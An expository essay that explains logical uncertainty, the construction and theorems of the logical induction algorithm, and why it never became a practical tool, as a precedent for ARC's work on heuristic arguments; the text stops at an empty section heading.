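# Logical induction as a precedent for a formal theory of heuristic arguments

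## The problem of being uncertain about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows, when one has not worked them out. For example, the definition of π determines its 87,653rd digit, but almost nobody who knows the definition could say whether that digit is odd or even. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, contrast this with the more familiar kind of uncertainty by imagining a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of its output. If the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, they have to look at the coin, because thinking will not tell them how it landed. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they can resolve their uncertainty only by thinking, since there is nothing left to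 observe.

People regularly handle the second situation fairly well. The $10^{100}$th digit of π is far beyond the reach of any computer, but most people would give each possible digit about a one in ten chance. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) points out that this is odd, because the digit is a mathematical fact and nothing about it is random. Mathematicians likewise judge how probable a conjecture is before anyone has proved or refuted it.

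Standard probability theory does not allow such views. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that $\varphi$ is true.

1. Since $\varphi$ is true, "if 1 + 1 = 2, then $\varphi$" is true too, and a long enough calculation proves it.
2. Whenever $A$ implies $B$, the laws of probability require $P(A) \le P(B)$.
3. So $P(\varphi) \ge P(1+1=2) = 1$.

If the digit is not 7, the same steps applied to "not $\varphi$" give $P(\varphi) = 0$. Either way, assigning $\varphi$ a probability of 1/10 violates the laws of probability. A perfect Bayesian, meaning a reasoner whose beliefs obey these laws exactly, must be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has thought of yet. This property is called logical omniscience.

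### Attempts before 2016

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950, and proposed weaker rules for reasoners with limited powers of deduction. The logician Haim Gaifman gave the strong rules their standard form in 1964. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which an assignment of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* if every theorem has probability 1 and the probability that either of two provably incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman showed that any such assignment is a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of marking every sentence true or false. Coherent probabilities therefore allow doubt only about sentences that the axioms cannot settle. They allow none about the digits of π, or about the output of any program that eventually stops, because a record of the program's steps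 proves its output. They describe a reasoner who has finished thinking after an infinite time, and no algorithm can compute them.

The obvious repair is to require $P(A) \le P(B)$ only once the reasoner has proved that $A$ implies $B$. Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967. It removes the contradiction, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which was the original question. In the same year as Hacking, Leonard Savage wanted a theory that would also account for the effort of thinking. Ellery Eells criticized the betting argument for the laws of probability, according to which a reasoner who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets (a "Dutch book") that loses money whatever happens. He observed in 1990 that a bookmaker can do this to anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows.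 The argument would therefore count anyone who lacks such a fact as irrational, and both Hacking and Eells called for a weaker version.

In 2012, Abram Demski proposed an algorithm that keeps revising its probabilities forever, and the values they settle on are coherent. But this constrains the probabilities very little at any finite time. For example, if a program prints a single number when given the input 7, an algorithm that is coherent only in the limit may give probability 1 to both "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" until it has had time to run the program, by which time the probabilities are no longer needed. Marcus Hutter and others described another attractive way to assign probabilities in 2013, and in the same year Will Sawin and Demski showed that no algorithm could even approximate it.

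Part of the trouble was that nobody could say what would count as a solution, so researchers listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have and studied which of them could be satisfied at once. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen from the literature. For example, a reasoner's 30% claims should turn out true about 30% of the time, and it should not be certain of a statement without a proof. Another property, attributed to Gaifman, is that belief in a universal law should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more of its instances. The list also includes being usable in practice. Such a list is useful for checking a proposal, but it doesn't show which properties to drop when they conflict, as some do. Sawin and Demski proved that no computable method can approach an ideal set of beliefs that satisfies Gaifman's rule, avoids unproved certainties and is coherent in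 even a weak sense.

### Why people worried about AI took it up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, founded in 2000, that now works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on foundational mathematics. Its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), explains why it cared about digits of π. The agenda describes a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that drops a ball down one of two chutes. An ordinary reasoner can know exactly which machine is in the box and still have no idea where the ball will come out. Soares and Fallenstein argue that nearly all the reasoning of a smarter-than-human AI would be like this, since it would have to judge the consequences of plans and the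 effects of software without tracing every step. Trusting such a system requires knowing what it means to do that kind of reasoning well, and in 2014 there was no theory of it.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a further paper by Soares and Fallenstein, gave a practical reason for seeking a better theory: researchers need it "to develop the tools necessary to construct highly reliable artificial reasoners."

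An obvious objection is that real AI systems do not prove theorems. Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not run on logic. He was responding to twelve anonymous reviewers whom the funder Open Philanthropy had asked to assess three of the institute's papers (*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, 2016). He explained that sentences of logic were the easiest place to begin because mathematicians already had good machinery for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He thought the real disagreement with the reviewers was about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, which he expected to be very hard. Someone who expects testing and ordinary engineering to be enough has much less reason to want the theory.

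### Two halves of the problem

Any solution has to weaken coherence somewhere. One way to escape the three-line argument is to treat "$\varphi$" and "not $\varphi$" as labels with unrelated probabilities. One of the reviewers made roughly this point, and Soares conceded it but added that such probabilities don't help in reasoning about logic. The difficulty is to give up omniscience while keeping enough structure to be useful.

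In April 2016 MIRI's researchers released two papers that split the problem of logical uncertainty in two. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* illustrates the problem with a programmer who must choose between two sorting methods for a particular set of data. Running both would show which is faster, but would defeat the purpose of choosing. Without running either, the programmer could use two kinds of knowledge. The first is how claims are logically related. "Quicksort is faster here" and "mergesort is faster here" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should sum to at most 1. The second is how often each method has been faster on similar data. If quicksort has won 90% of the time, then 90% is a sensible starting point, although somebody still has to decide what counts as similar.

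*Inductive Coherence* deals with logical relations. Write $M_n(\phi)$ for the probability that an algorithm gives to the sentence $\phi$ in its $n$th round of thinking. Suppose that an efficient program (one that runs in polynomial time) can list triples of sentences $\phi_n, \psi_n, \chi_n$, and that in each triple it is provable that exactly one sentence is true. The main condition is then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \big( M_n(\phi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n) \big) = 1.$$

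Each term contains $n$ twice, once for the round and once for the sentence. The algorithm therefore has to have roughly sensible probabilities for the $n$th triple by the $n$th round, whereas Demski's algorithm had to get each sentence right eventually. Suppose $\phi_n$ runs through a list of theorems and the other two members of each triple are a fixed contradiction, whose probability must go to 0. Then $M_n(\phi_n)$ must go to 1. So if some efficient method can pick out theorems, the algorithm gives them probabilities close to 1 about as soon as that method lists them, even if the length of their shortest proofs grows faster than any exponential. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a modified version of Demski's algorithm meets the condition. They also warn that the guarantee is in terms of rounds, not running time, and that a single round may take exponential time or worse.

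Work on frequencies had begun a little earlier, with *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. In it, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask for the probability that the first digit of $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, a tower of more than seven trillion threes, is a 1. The number is too large to write out, but it is a power of three, and the first digits of powers of three provably follow Benford's law, under which a 1 leads about 30.1% of the time. With no better information, 30.1% seems to be the only reasonable answer. The paper gives an algorithm that finds such answers by searching for a simple class of similar statements whose pattern of truth and falsehood looks random to every quick test. Its inventors say the algorithm is too slow for practical use.

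The second of the April papers, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), treats the same matter as a forecasting problem with very late feedback. A reasoner that predicts large computations after watching small ones must wait longer and longer to find out whether it was right. The paper shows that these delays undermine the usual way of comparing forecasters, which is to add up their errors. Suppose forecasters must predict the first of a series of fair coin tosses once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, making all their predictions for a toss before seeing the result. The right forecast is always 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A forecaster who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Because each toss accounts for about nine tenths of all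 the predictions so far, every time the coin lands heads this forecaster's total error falls below that of the forecaster who says 50%, and this keeps happening however long the sequence runs.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, avoids this problem by scoring forecasters only on predictions made after the answer to the previous scored prediction came in, so a forecaster can't be rewarded repeatedly for guessing one outcome. They prove that if one of the forecasters available to EvOp is optimal on some part of the sequence, EvOp's performance there approaches that forecaster's. This is a strong assumption, and the theorem guarantees nothing without it. The proof also mainly concerns random environments, where the "right" probability has a clear meaning, so it doesn't address what the right probability is for a digit of π. They say that EvOp is not practical and describe their bounds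 on its convergence time as very, very weak.

Neither paper greatly impressed the anonymous reviewers, and Soares agreed that neither was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in them because the simple method for each half seemed incompatible with the simple method for the other. Within months, the attempt to combine them led to logical induction, which replaces both sets of conditions with the single requirement that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner's probabilities. When one reviewer complained that algorithms which search through all proofs take exponential time, Soares answered that "we're not looking for practical algorithms". He considered even a hopelessly slow algorithm progress, because the best existing theories of ideal prediction were not computable.

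### What counts as a tool

That answer is fair but limited, and it doesn't fit easily with the 2015 announcement's hope for tools, partly because Soares and Fallenstein use the word "tools" broadly. Nobody can search the full tree of a chess game, but they call game trees and backtracking the "conceptual tools" of computer chess because without those ideas nobody could explain why a practical chess program should work.

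Here, "tool" means only a procedure that someone can feasibly run on an actual AI system to learn or change something about it. A theorem is not a tool, even if it is about an algorithm. The proof that EvOp converges, for example, doesn't help someone who can't wait for it to converge. Definitions, such as that of coherence, and ways of thinking, such as picturing chess as a tree, are not tools either. Any of these may be worth more than a given tool, and may lead to one later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, described such a path in an email that Soares printed with his comments. His example was the problem of building an AI that has no motive to interfere with its off switch. First people realise that the problem is open, then someone solves it for a machine with unlimited computing power, and "much later" someone finds a version that works with real machine learning, which is the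 first result that counts as a tool.

The narrow sense of "tool" is a demanding standard for logical induction, whose inventors mainly wanted understanding. It suits a theory of heuristic arguments much better. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, looks for formal, mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. In *Returning to ARC*, which announces his return as executive director, Paul Christiano (2026) says he wants techniques that find such explanations and then use them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour. A procedure that did this with a reasonable amount of computation would be a tool even in the narrow sense.

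Christiano starts from a larger version of the puzzle about π. A language model's parameters are all stored in a file, and its answers follow from them by arithmetic. Yet he writes that the only way to learn how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem is to run it and count. ARC hopes to do better with heuristic estimators, programs that turn non-rigorous arguments about a quantity into a best estimate of it.

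ARC is the second group of theorists to start from uncertainty about the results of known computations and look for a formal account of good reasoning short of proof. The first group found one, logical induction, but called its own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and ten years later no tool has come from it. How far should that lower expectations of ARC?

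## How logical induction works

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Suppose a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 70% ought to be equally willing to buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who must offer such trades to anyone, on every sentence of a formal language. They require that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits. Most of their paper is spent making this requirement precise, finding an algorithm that meets it, and proving what else must be true of any reasoner who meets it.

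### From prices to exploitation

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. $P_n(\phi)$, the price on day $n$ of a share in the sentence $\phi$, is always a fraction between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in column by column. Writing the beliefs out this way separates what the reasoner believes today from what it could work out with more time. For example, anyone can see that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but most people have to count a long row of ones to know whether its sum is even.

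The *deductive process* is a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ contains the sentences proved by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is slow, and a good reasoner should assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before the process proves them.

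The definition uses *worlds* to value the shares that traders hold in sentences nobody has settled yet. A world marks every sentence as true or false. It is open on day $n$ if it marks everything in $D_n$ as true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". An open world cannot mark both a sentence and its negation as true. But until the deductive process has shown that no digit is both even and odd, it may mark both "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd" as true. Many open worlds are therefore mathematically impossible, and no algorithm can recognise every mathematical impossibility. However, for any finite list of sentences, a computer can use truth tables to check which combinations of truth values are open.

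A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. A strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to and including today's into an order. It must be built from prices, fractions, addition, multiplication and a couple of similar operations, so the size of the order varies continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may buy less of a sentence as its price climbs towards 50 cents, but it can't buy a whole share at every price below 50 cents and sell one at 50. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$.

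Suppose a trader buys three shares of $\phi$ at 40 cents and sells two shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for a net payment of 60 cents. If both sentences are true, it collects 3 dollars and owes 2, so it is 40 cents ahead. If only $\phi$ is true, it is 2.40 dollars ahead. If only $\psi$ is true, it is 2.60 dollars behind, and if neither is true, it loses its 60 cents. While all four combinations are possible, its holdings are worth between −2.60 and +2.40 dollars. If the deductive process then proves $\phi$, only the first two combinations remain possible and the range narrows to between +0.40 and +2.40 dollars, although $\psi$ is as uncertain as before.

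Now write $T_i$ for everything the trader buys, sells and pays on day $i$, and $W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n)$ for the worth, in the world $W$, of all it has accumulated by day $n$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of numbers

$$\big\{\, W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ open on day } n \,\big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Any such market is a *logical inductor*.

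If a reasonably fast program could follow a strategy, and the strategy's net losses can never exceed some fixed sum, then its winnings against a logical inductor must also stay below some fixed sum forever.

The criterion allows traders to win a limited amount. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 dollars and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. If the market instead raises the price to a dollar on day 100, the trader keeps its roughly 50 dollars but earns nothing more, and the market can still satisfy the criterion. This answers Eells's objection that a bookmaker can always beat someone who lacks a logical fact. A bookmaker who knows one extra theorem can win a little, but winning without limit requires an efficient method for repeatedly finding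 such advantages.

A trader can profit from shares that never pay out. If it buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, it spends 5 dollars. Once the deductive process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every open world, even if the axioms can never settle either sentence. Possible gains also count towards exploiting the market. The trader's worth must be bounded below across all open worlds, but it has to keep rising in only some of them.

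### A trader who bets on the digits of π

Suppose a market prices every claim of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7. A trader that buys one share in each of 1,000 such claims pays 50 dollars and, once the digits are computed, collects about 100 dollars, one for each true claim.

Taken literally, the example fails because a computer can work out the $n$th digit of π in polynomial time. An efficient trader could calculate each digit and buy only the true claims, so it could exploit a price of 10% as easily as one of 5%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore make their $n$th claim about the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number with more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe. They assume that no efficient method can predict these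 digits.

Such claims take a very long time to settle. Suppose the trader buys a share every day whatever happens. The deductive process falls further behind, so the number of unsettled shares grows without bound. There is always an open world in which all of them are worthless and the trader has lost 5 cents on each. After a million unsettled purchases, it could have lost $50,000. Its worth has no lower bound, so it does not exploit the market, even though its bets are good.

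The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof buys more slowly. It never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled claims, so it buys again only as earlier claims settle. Checking whether a claim has settled might take too long for an efficient program, so on day $n$ the trader checks for only a limited number of steps and treats the claim as unsettled if it has not found the answer. EvOp handled late feedback in a similar way.

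With this rule the trader has at most 5 cents at stake on unsettled claims. Each claim settles eventually, so the trader can keep buying indefinitely. After $N$ settled purchases it has spent $0.05N$ dollars and collected about $0.10N$, a profit of about $0.05N$. Bad luck may cause temporary losses, but if the share of sevens among its purchases tends to 10%, those losses are bounded while its profits grow without limit. The thousand purchases still cost 50 dollars and bring in about 100, but they take an unimaginably long time, which the criterion allows because it has no deadline.

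A market that stays at 5% is therefore not a logical inductor. Neither is one that keeps returning to 9%, because a trader that buys whenever the price is 9 cents or less gains about a cent per share. If the price keeps returning to 12%, a trader can profit by selling, because it receives 12 cents per share and pays out a dollar about one time in ten. For any margin around 10%, the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ can fall outside it only finitely many times, so this price must tend to 10%. The price of each claim later moves to 0 or 1 as its answer arrives.

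The general theorem is *Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies*. It concerns a sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that an efficient program can write down and that the axioms can settle one by one. The sequence must look random to efficient observers, in the following sense: any efficient rule for picking out infinitely many of the sentences, even a rule that looks at the market's prices, ends up with the same proportion $p$ of true ones. Then

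$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi_n) = p.$$

The condition about rules is necessary. If some rule could pick out claims that were true 20% of the time, a trader would follow it and buy those claims at 10 cents.

### Building a market that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process by constructing an algorithm. The algorithm merges all efficient traders into a single trader and then, each day, finds prices at which the merged trader has almost nothing to gain.

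The algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm can't simply filter out the inefficient ones. Instead, it lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, it runs the program on day $n$ for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader makes no trade. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no others.

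The algorithm limits each trader's losses before adding the traders together, because otherwise a foolish trader's unlimited losses could cancel out a clever trader's winnings. It gives each trader a budget of $b$ dollars and scales down any trade that could take the trader's worth below $-b$ in some open world. If the trader's own strategy would already have lost the whole budget in some open world on an earlier day, the algorithm stops it from trading. Budgets don't change the trades of a trader that would never have come near its limit. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good strategy needs, so the algorithm runs each trader separately with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on.

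The algorithm then merges all these copies into one trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. The $k$th trader on the list joins on day $k$, and its copy with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The weights shrink fast enough that the firm as a whole can never lose more than

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

If the tenth trader exploits the market with a budget of 3 dollars, the firm receives $2^{-13}$, or 1/8192, of that trader's winnings. Because those winnings are unlimited, the firm's share is also unlimited. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, and the algorithm only has to prevent the firm from exploiting it.

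It does this by choosing each day's prices after seeing the firm's strategy for the day. Suppose first that a trader deals in one sentence and its demand falls as the price $p$ rises, so that it demands $10 - 100p$ shares. It buys five shares at 5 cents, sells five at 15 cents, and does nothing at 10 cents. The algorithm sets the price at 10 cents, so the trader can't gain that day, whether the sentence is true or false. If a trader would buy at every price, the algorithm charges it a dollar per share, which is the most a share can be worth. If it would sell at every price, the algorithm pays it nothing.

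If the firm traded in only one sentence, continuity would be enough, because a demand that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between. But the firm trades in many sentences at once, and its demand for one may depend on the prices of the others. For example, one of its members might compare the prices of $\phi$ and "not not $\phi$", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, without assessing whether $\phi$ is true. Changing one price to cancel the demand for one sentence can then create demand for another, so the algorithm can't solve for the prices one at a time.

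Brouwer's fixed-point theorem takes care of this. Suppose a continuous rule sends every point of a cube, of any finite number of dimensions, to a point of the same cube. By the theorem, the rule leaves at least one point where it is. Here a point of the cube is a list of prices between 0 and 1 for the sentences that the firm trades in that day. Write $T(V)[\phi]$ for the number of shares of $\phi$ that the firm would buy at the price list $V$. Garrabrant and colleagues use the rule

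$$\text{new price of } \phi = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(V)[\phi])\big).$$

The rule raises the price of anything the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell, keeping prices between 0 and 1. It does this by adding a number of shares to a price, which makes no economic sense but works. If the rule leaves a price unchanged, the firm either doesn't trade that sentence, buys it for a dollar, or sells it for nothing. So if the rule leaves every price unchanged, the day's trade can't make money in any world. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, calls such prices the trader's "fair prices".

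Brouwer's theorem guarantees that fair prices exist but does not specify them. The algorithm finds an approximation by trying one list of fractions after another until it reaches one at which the firm's trade on day $n$ is worth at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. The firm's total winnings therefore never exceed $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1$ dollar. Since the firm does not exploit the market, no efficient trader does.

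The deductive process affects this construction only through the traders' budgets. Suppose it proves $\phi$ while the price of $\phi$ is still low. In every world that remains open, traders that bet against $\phi$ have lost money, which shrinks their budgets. Traders that bought $\phi$ have gained and can keep buying, and soon only a price close to a dollar will limit the firm's demand. The algorithm does not depend on what $\phi$ means. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it could receive proofs that identify sentences only by number, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", and still arrive at accurate beliefs about arithmetic.

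Forecasting theorists already had a version of the price-setting step that handles one sentence at a time. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, a working paper from November 2004, describes a game in which a player called Skeptic bets against the probabilities of a player called Forecaster. In each round, Skeptic first announces its bet as a continuous function of the probability. Forecaster then picks a probability at which the bet is zero, or an extreme one if no such probability exists, so Skeptic's capital never grows, whatever the outcome. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) credits this method, called defensive forecasting, to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, who set it out in *Defensive forecasting*, but *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the continuous version back to Levin. Logical induction extends the method to infinitely many logically related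 sentences and to a Skeptic that combines all efficient strategies. It also drops the assumption that the outcome of each forecast is known before the next forecast is due.

### What is true of every logical inductor

The theorems below hold for any logical inductor, as long as the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent. Their proofs mostly follow the π example by showing that if the prices lacked the stated property, some efficient trader could exploit the market.

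The *Convergence* theorem is that the price of every sentence $\phi$ converges to a limit, $P_\infty(\phi)$. Otherwise the price would infinitely often fall below one level, say 40 cents, and rise above a higher one, say 60 cents. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low, sell it when the price was high, and make at least 20 cents per round. The trader must hold only one share at a time to limit its risk. If it bought ten shares before the first sale, a hundred before the second and a thousand before the third, it would profit on every batch, but its risk would be unbounded.

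The *Limit Coherence* theorem states that these limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense, as those of Demski's algorithm were. *Non-Dogmatism* states that if the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence sank towards zero, a trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price reached 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reached 25, and so on. It could buy any number of shares without spending more than its dollar. The axioms never rule out that the sentence is true, so the trader's possible winnings would have no limit, though it might never collect them.

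Other guarantees concern finite days. *Inductive Coherence* had already achieved one of these, *Provability Induction*. If an efficient program can list the theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, the price $P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1, however long their proofs are. Imagine a very slow program that in fact prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms can't prove this in general. The claim can be proved for any particular input by running the program, but this may take far more than $n$ days for the $n$th input. A logical inductor still comes to give the $n$th claim a probability close to 1 by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could start to believe new ones before verifying them. Provability Induction is a special case of the theorem about π, since a sequence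 of theorems is true with frequency 1 however one samples it.

A logical inductor also learns how sentences constrain one another. For example, the same slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$, so exactly one of the three claims about its output is true. The theorem on *Learning Exclusive-Exhaustive Relationships* shows that the sum of the prices of the three claims on day $n$ tends to 1, and the same holds for groups of any fixed size. *Inductive Coherence* had required this for groups of three. A stronger theorem, *Affine Coherence*, extends the result to all linear relations that an efficient program can list. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true but nobody can tell which three, the seven prices will eventually add up to about 3, while proofs and other relations move the individual prices. Together with the result about frequencies, this solves both subproblems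 that MIRI had separated.

Calibration needs more careful wording. Take a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down and that the axioms can settle, and pick out those whose price on their own day lies between, say, 75% and 85%. Suppose that there are infinitely many of these. *Recurring Calibration* is the theorem that if the proportion of true sentences among them settles down, it settles at a value between 75% and 85%. If it never settles down, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (In the exact statement, sentences priced very near the ends of the range count only in part.)

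The second case does occur, for the same reason that the usual way of comparing forecasters failed on repeated coin tosses. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, sentences come in ever larger blocks, and one unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. The right price for each sentence is 50%, but the proportion of true sentences never converges, because the latest block always outweighs the earlier ones.

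Calibration is also rather weak by itself, since a forecaster can dishonestly improve its record by giving 80% to a few statements it knows to be true. *Recurring Unbiasedness* rules out more of this. It applies to any efficient rule for selecting sentences, including rules that depend on the prices. If the average gap between price and truth over the selected sentences converges, it converges to zero, so the prices have no lasting average bias on those sentences.

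Finally, a logical inductor can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. The language of arithmetic can describe any computer program, including the one that calculates the prices, so some sentences are about the prices. One such sentence is "the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is between 60 and 70 cents". By the *Introspection* theorem, the price of this sentence on day $n$ tends to 1 on the days when it is true and to 0 on the days when it is false, apart from days when the price of $\phi_n$ is extremely close to 60 or 70 cents.

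That exception is needed because of sentences such as $\chi_n$, which is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. Traders should buy at any price below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true and a share is worth a dollar, and sell at 80 cents or more, because the sentence is then false and the share is worthless. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, they would trade at every price, so the definition requires continuous strategies. A trader with a continuous strategy that buys below 80 cents and sells above it must do neither at some price. *Paradox Resistance* is the result that $P_n(\chi_n)$ tends to 0.8. The price comes so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on, and the sentences look about 80% likely to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove theorems about a logical inductor's expectations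 of its own future beliefs.

The theorem *Closure Under Conditioning* shows that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom $\psi$ produces a logical inductor for the larger set of axioms. This is surprising because early prices can be so inconsistent that the usual formula would give a conditional probability of 1,200%, which the definition has to cap at 100%. Other theorems concern the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. If an efficient method generates programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to predict by day $n$ that the $n$th program will stop, often long before anyone could run it to the end. For programs that never stop, it may remain unsure whether they eventually will, but it learns not to expect them to stop within any computable number of steps.

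Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm has twelve of the seventeen properties of good reasoning that they had collected. They built it to have only two, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and the other ten follow from the criterion. This is their main evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, and it is strong because theorists had proposed most of the ten for independent reasons. The algorithm is not efficient and can't focus its computation on a particular question. It is unclear whether it reasons well about impossible suppositions or gives a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

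A logical inductor also fails Gaifman's rule about universal laws, though by Sawin and Demski's theorem some failure of this kind was unavoidable. One example is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor eventually assigns, on day $n$, a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols leads to a contradiction. But if the axioms are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute the general claim, so by Non-Dogmatism its probability never approaches 1.

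## Why logical induction did not become a tool

In the introduction to *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues explain why they did not expect anyone to use their algorithm. The algorithm wastes computation, it can't be directed at particular questions, and its good properties hold either only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. A better algorithm might reduce the first two problems. But the lack of good time bounds comes partly from the logical induction criterion, so every logical inductor shares it.

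### The cost of a day's prices

The paper gives no running time for the algorithm. The time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, and Garrabrant and colleagues left that order open because they were aiming for clear theorems rather than speed. Still, the construction clearly shows which steps take most of the time.

Each day the algorithm tries lists of prices until it finds one at which the trading firm can gain almost nothing in any world. Suppose the firm trades in only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents are precise enough. Each sentence then has 101 possible prices, so there are $101^{20}$, or about $10^{40}$, price lists. Twenty sentences can be true or false in about a million combinations, so checking one list can require valuing the trade a million times. Later days take more computation, because more traders have joined the firm and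 the gain the firm is allowed halves every day.

A cleverer search for prices would help, but it would not shorten the list of traders. The algorithm has no idea which strategies are sensible, so a useful one has to wait its turn and then starts with a tiny weight. Two facts from the construction limit how much such a trader can win before the market must stop it: the firm as a whole never gains more than 1 dollar, and its other members together never lose more than 2. The copy of the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$, so if it has won $G$ dollars, then

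$$2^{-k-b}\,G - 2 \le 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad G \le 3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

The trader who buys claims about distant digits of π pays 5 cents for claims that are worth 10 cents on average. If it is tenth on the list and has a budget of 1 dollar, this limit is 6,144 dollars. At an average profit of 5 cents per purchase, the trader needs more than 120,000 purchases to reach the limit, and it must wait for earlier claims to settle before buying again. If it is thousandth on the list, the limit is about $6 \times 10^{301}$ dollars. Until the trader gets near its limit, this argument gives no reason to expect the price to move from 5 cents to 10.

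Logical inductors are hard to approximate because the criterion covers every efficient trader, including those that win very slowly. A trader who gains one cent per century still makes unlimited money in the end, so an algorithm that keeps only the promising traders may fail to be a logical inductor. Many uncomputable or very slow methods have fast approximations with a guaranteed bound on the error, but nobody has found one for a procedure whose proof depends on trying every possibility.

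Anyone willing to give up some of the theorems can choose a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework isn't tied to polynomial time. A market that guards only against traders whose running time grows with the square of the day number, for example, would be "dumber" but faster. A later post, *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, proves that an ordinary logical inductor's prices, read only on certain days spaced further and further apart, form a market that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. The choice of traders is therefore only loosely connected to the prices, and "by day $n$" isn't a useful measure of speed until someone specifies how long a day takes.

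### No way to ask a question

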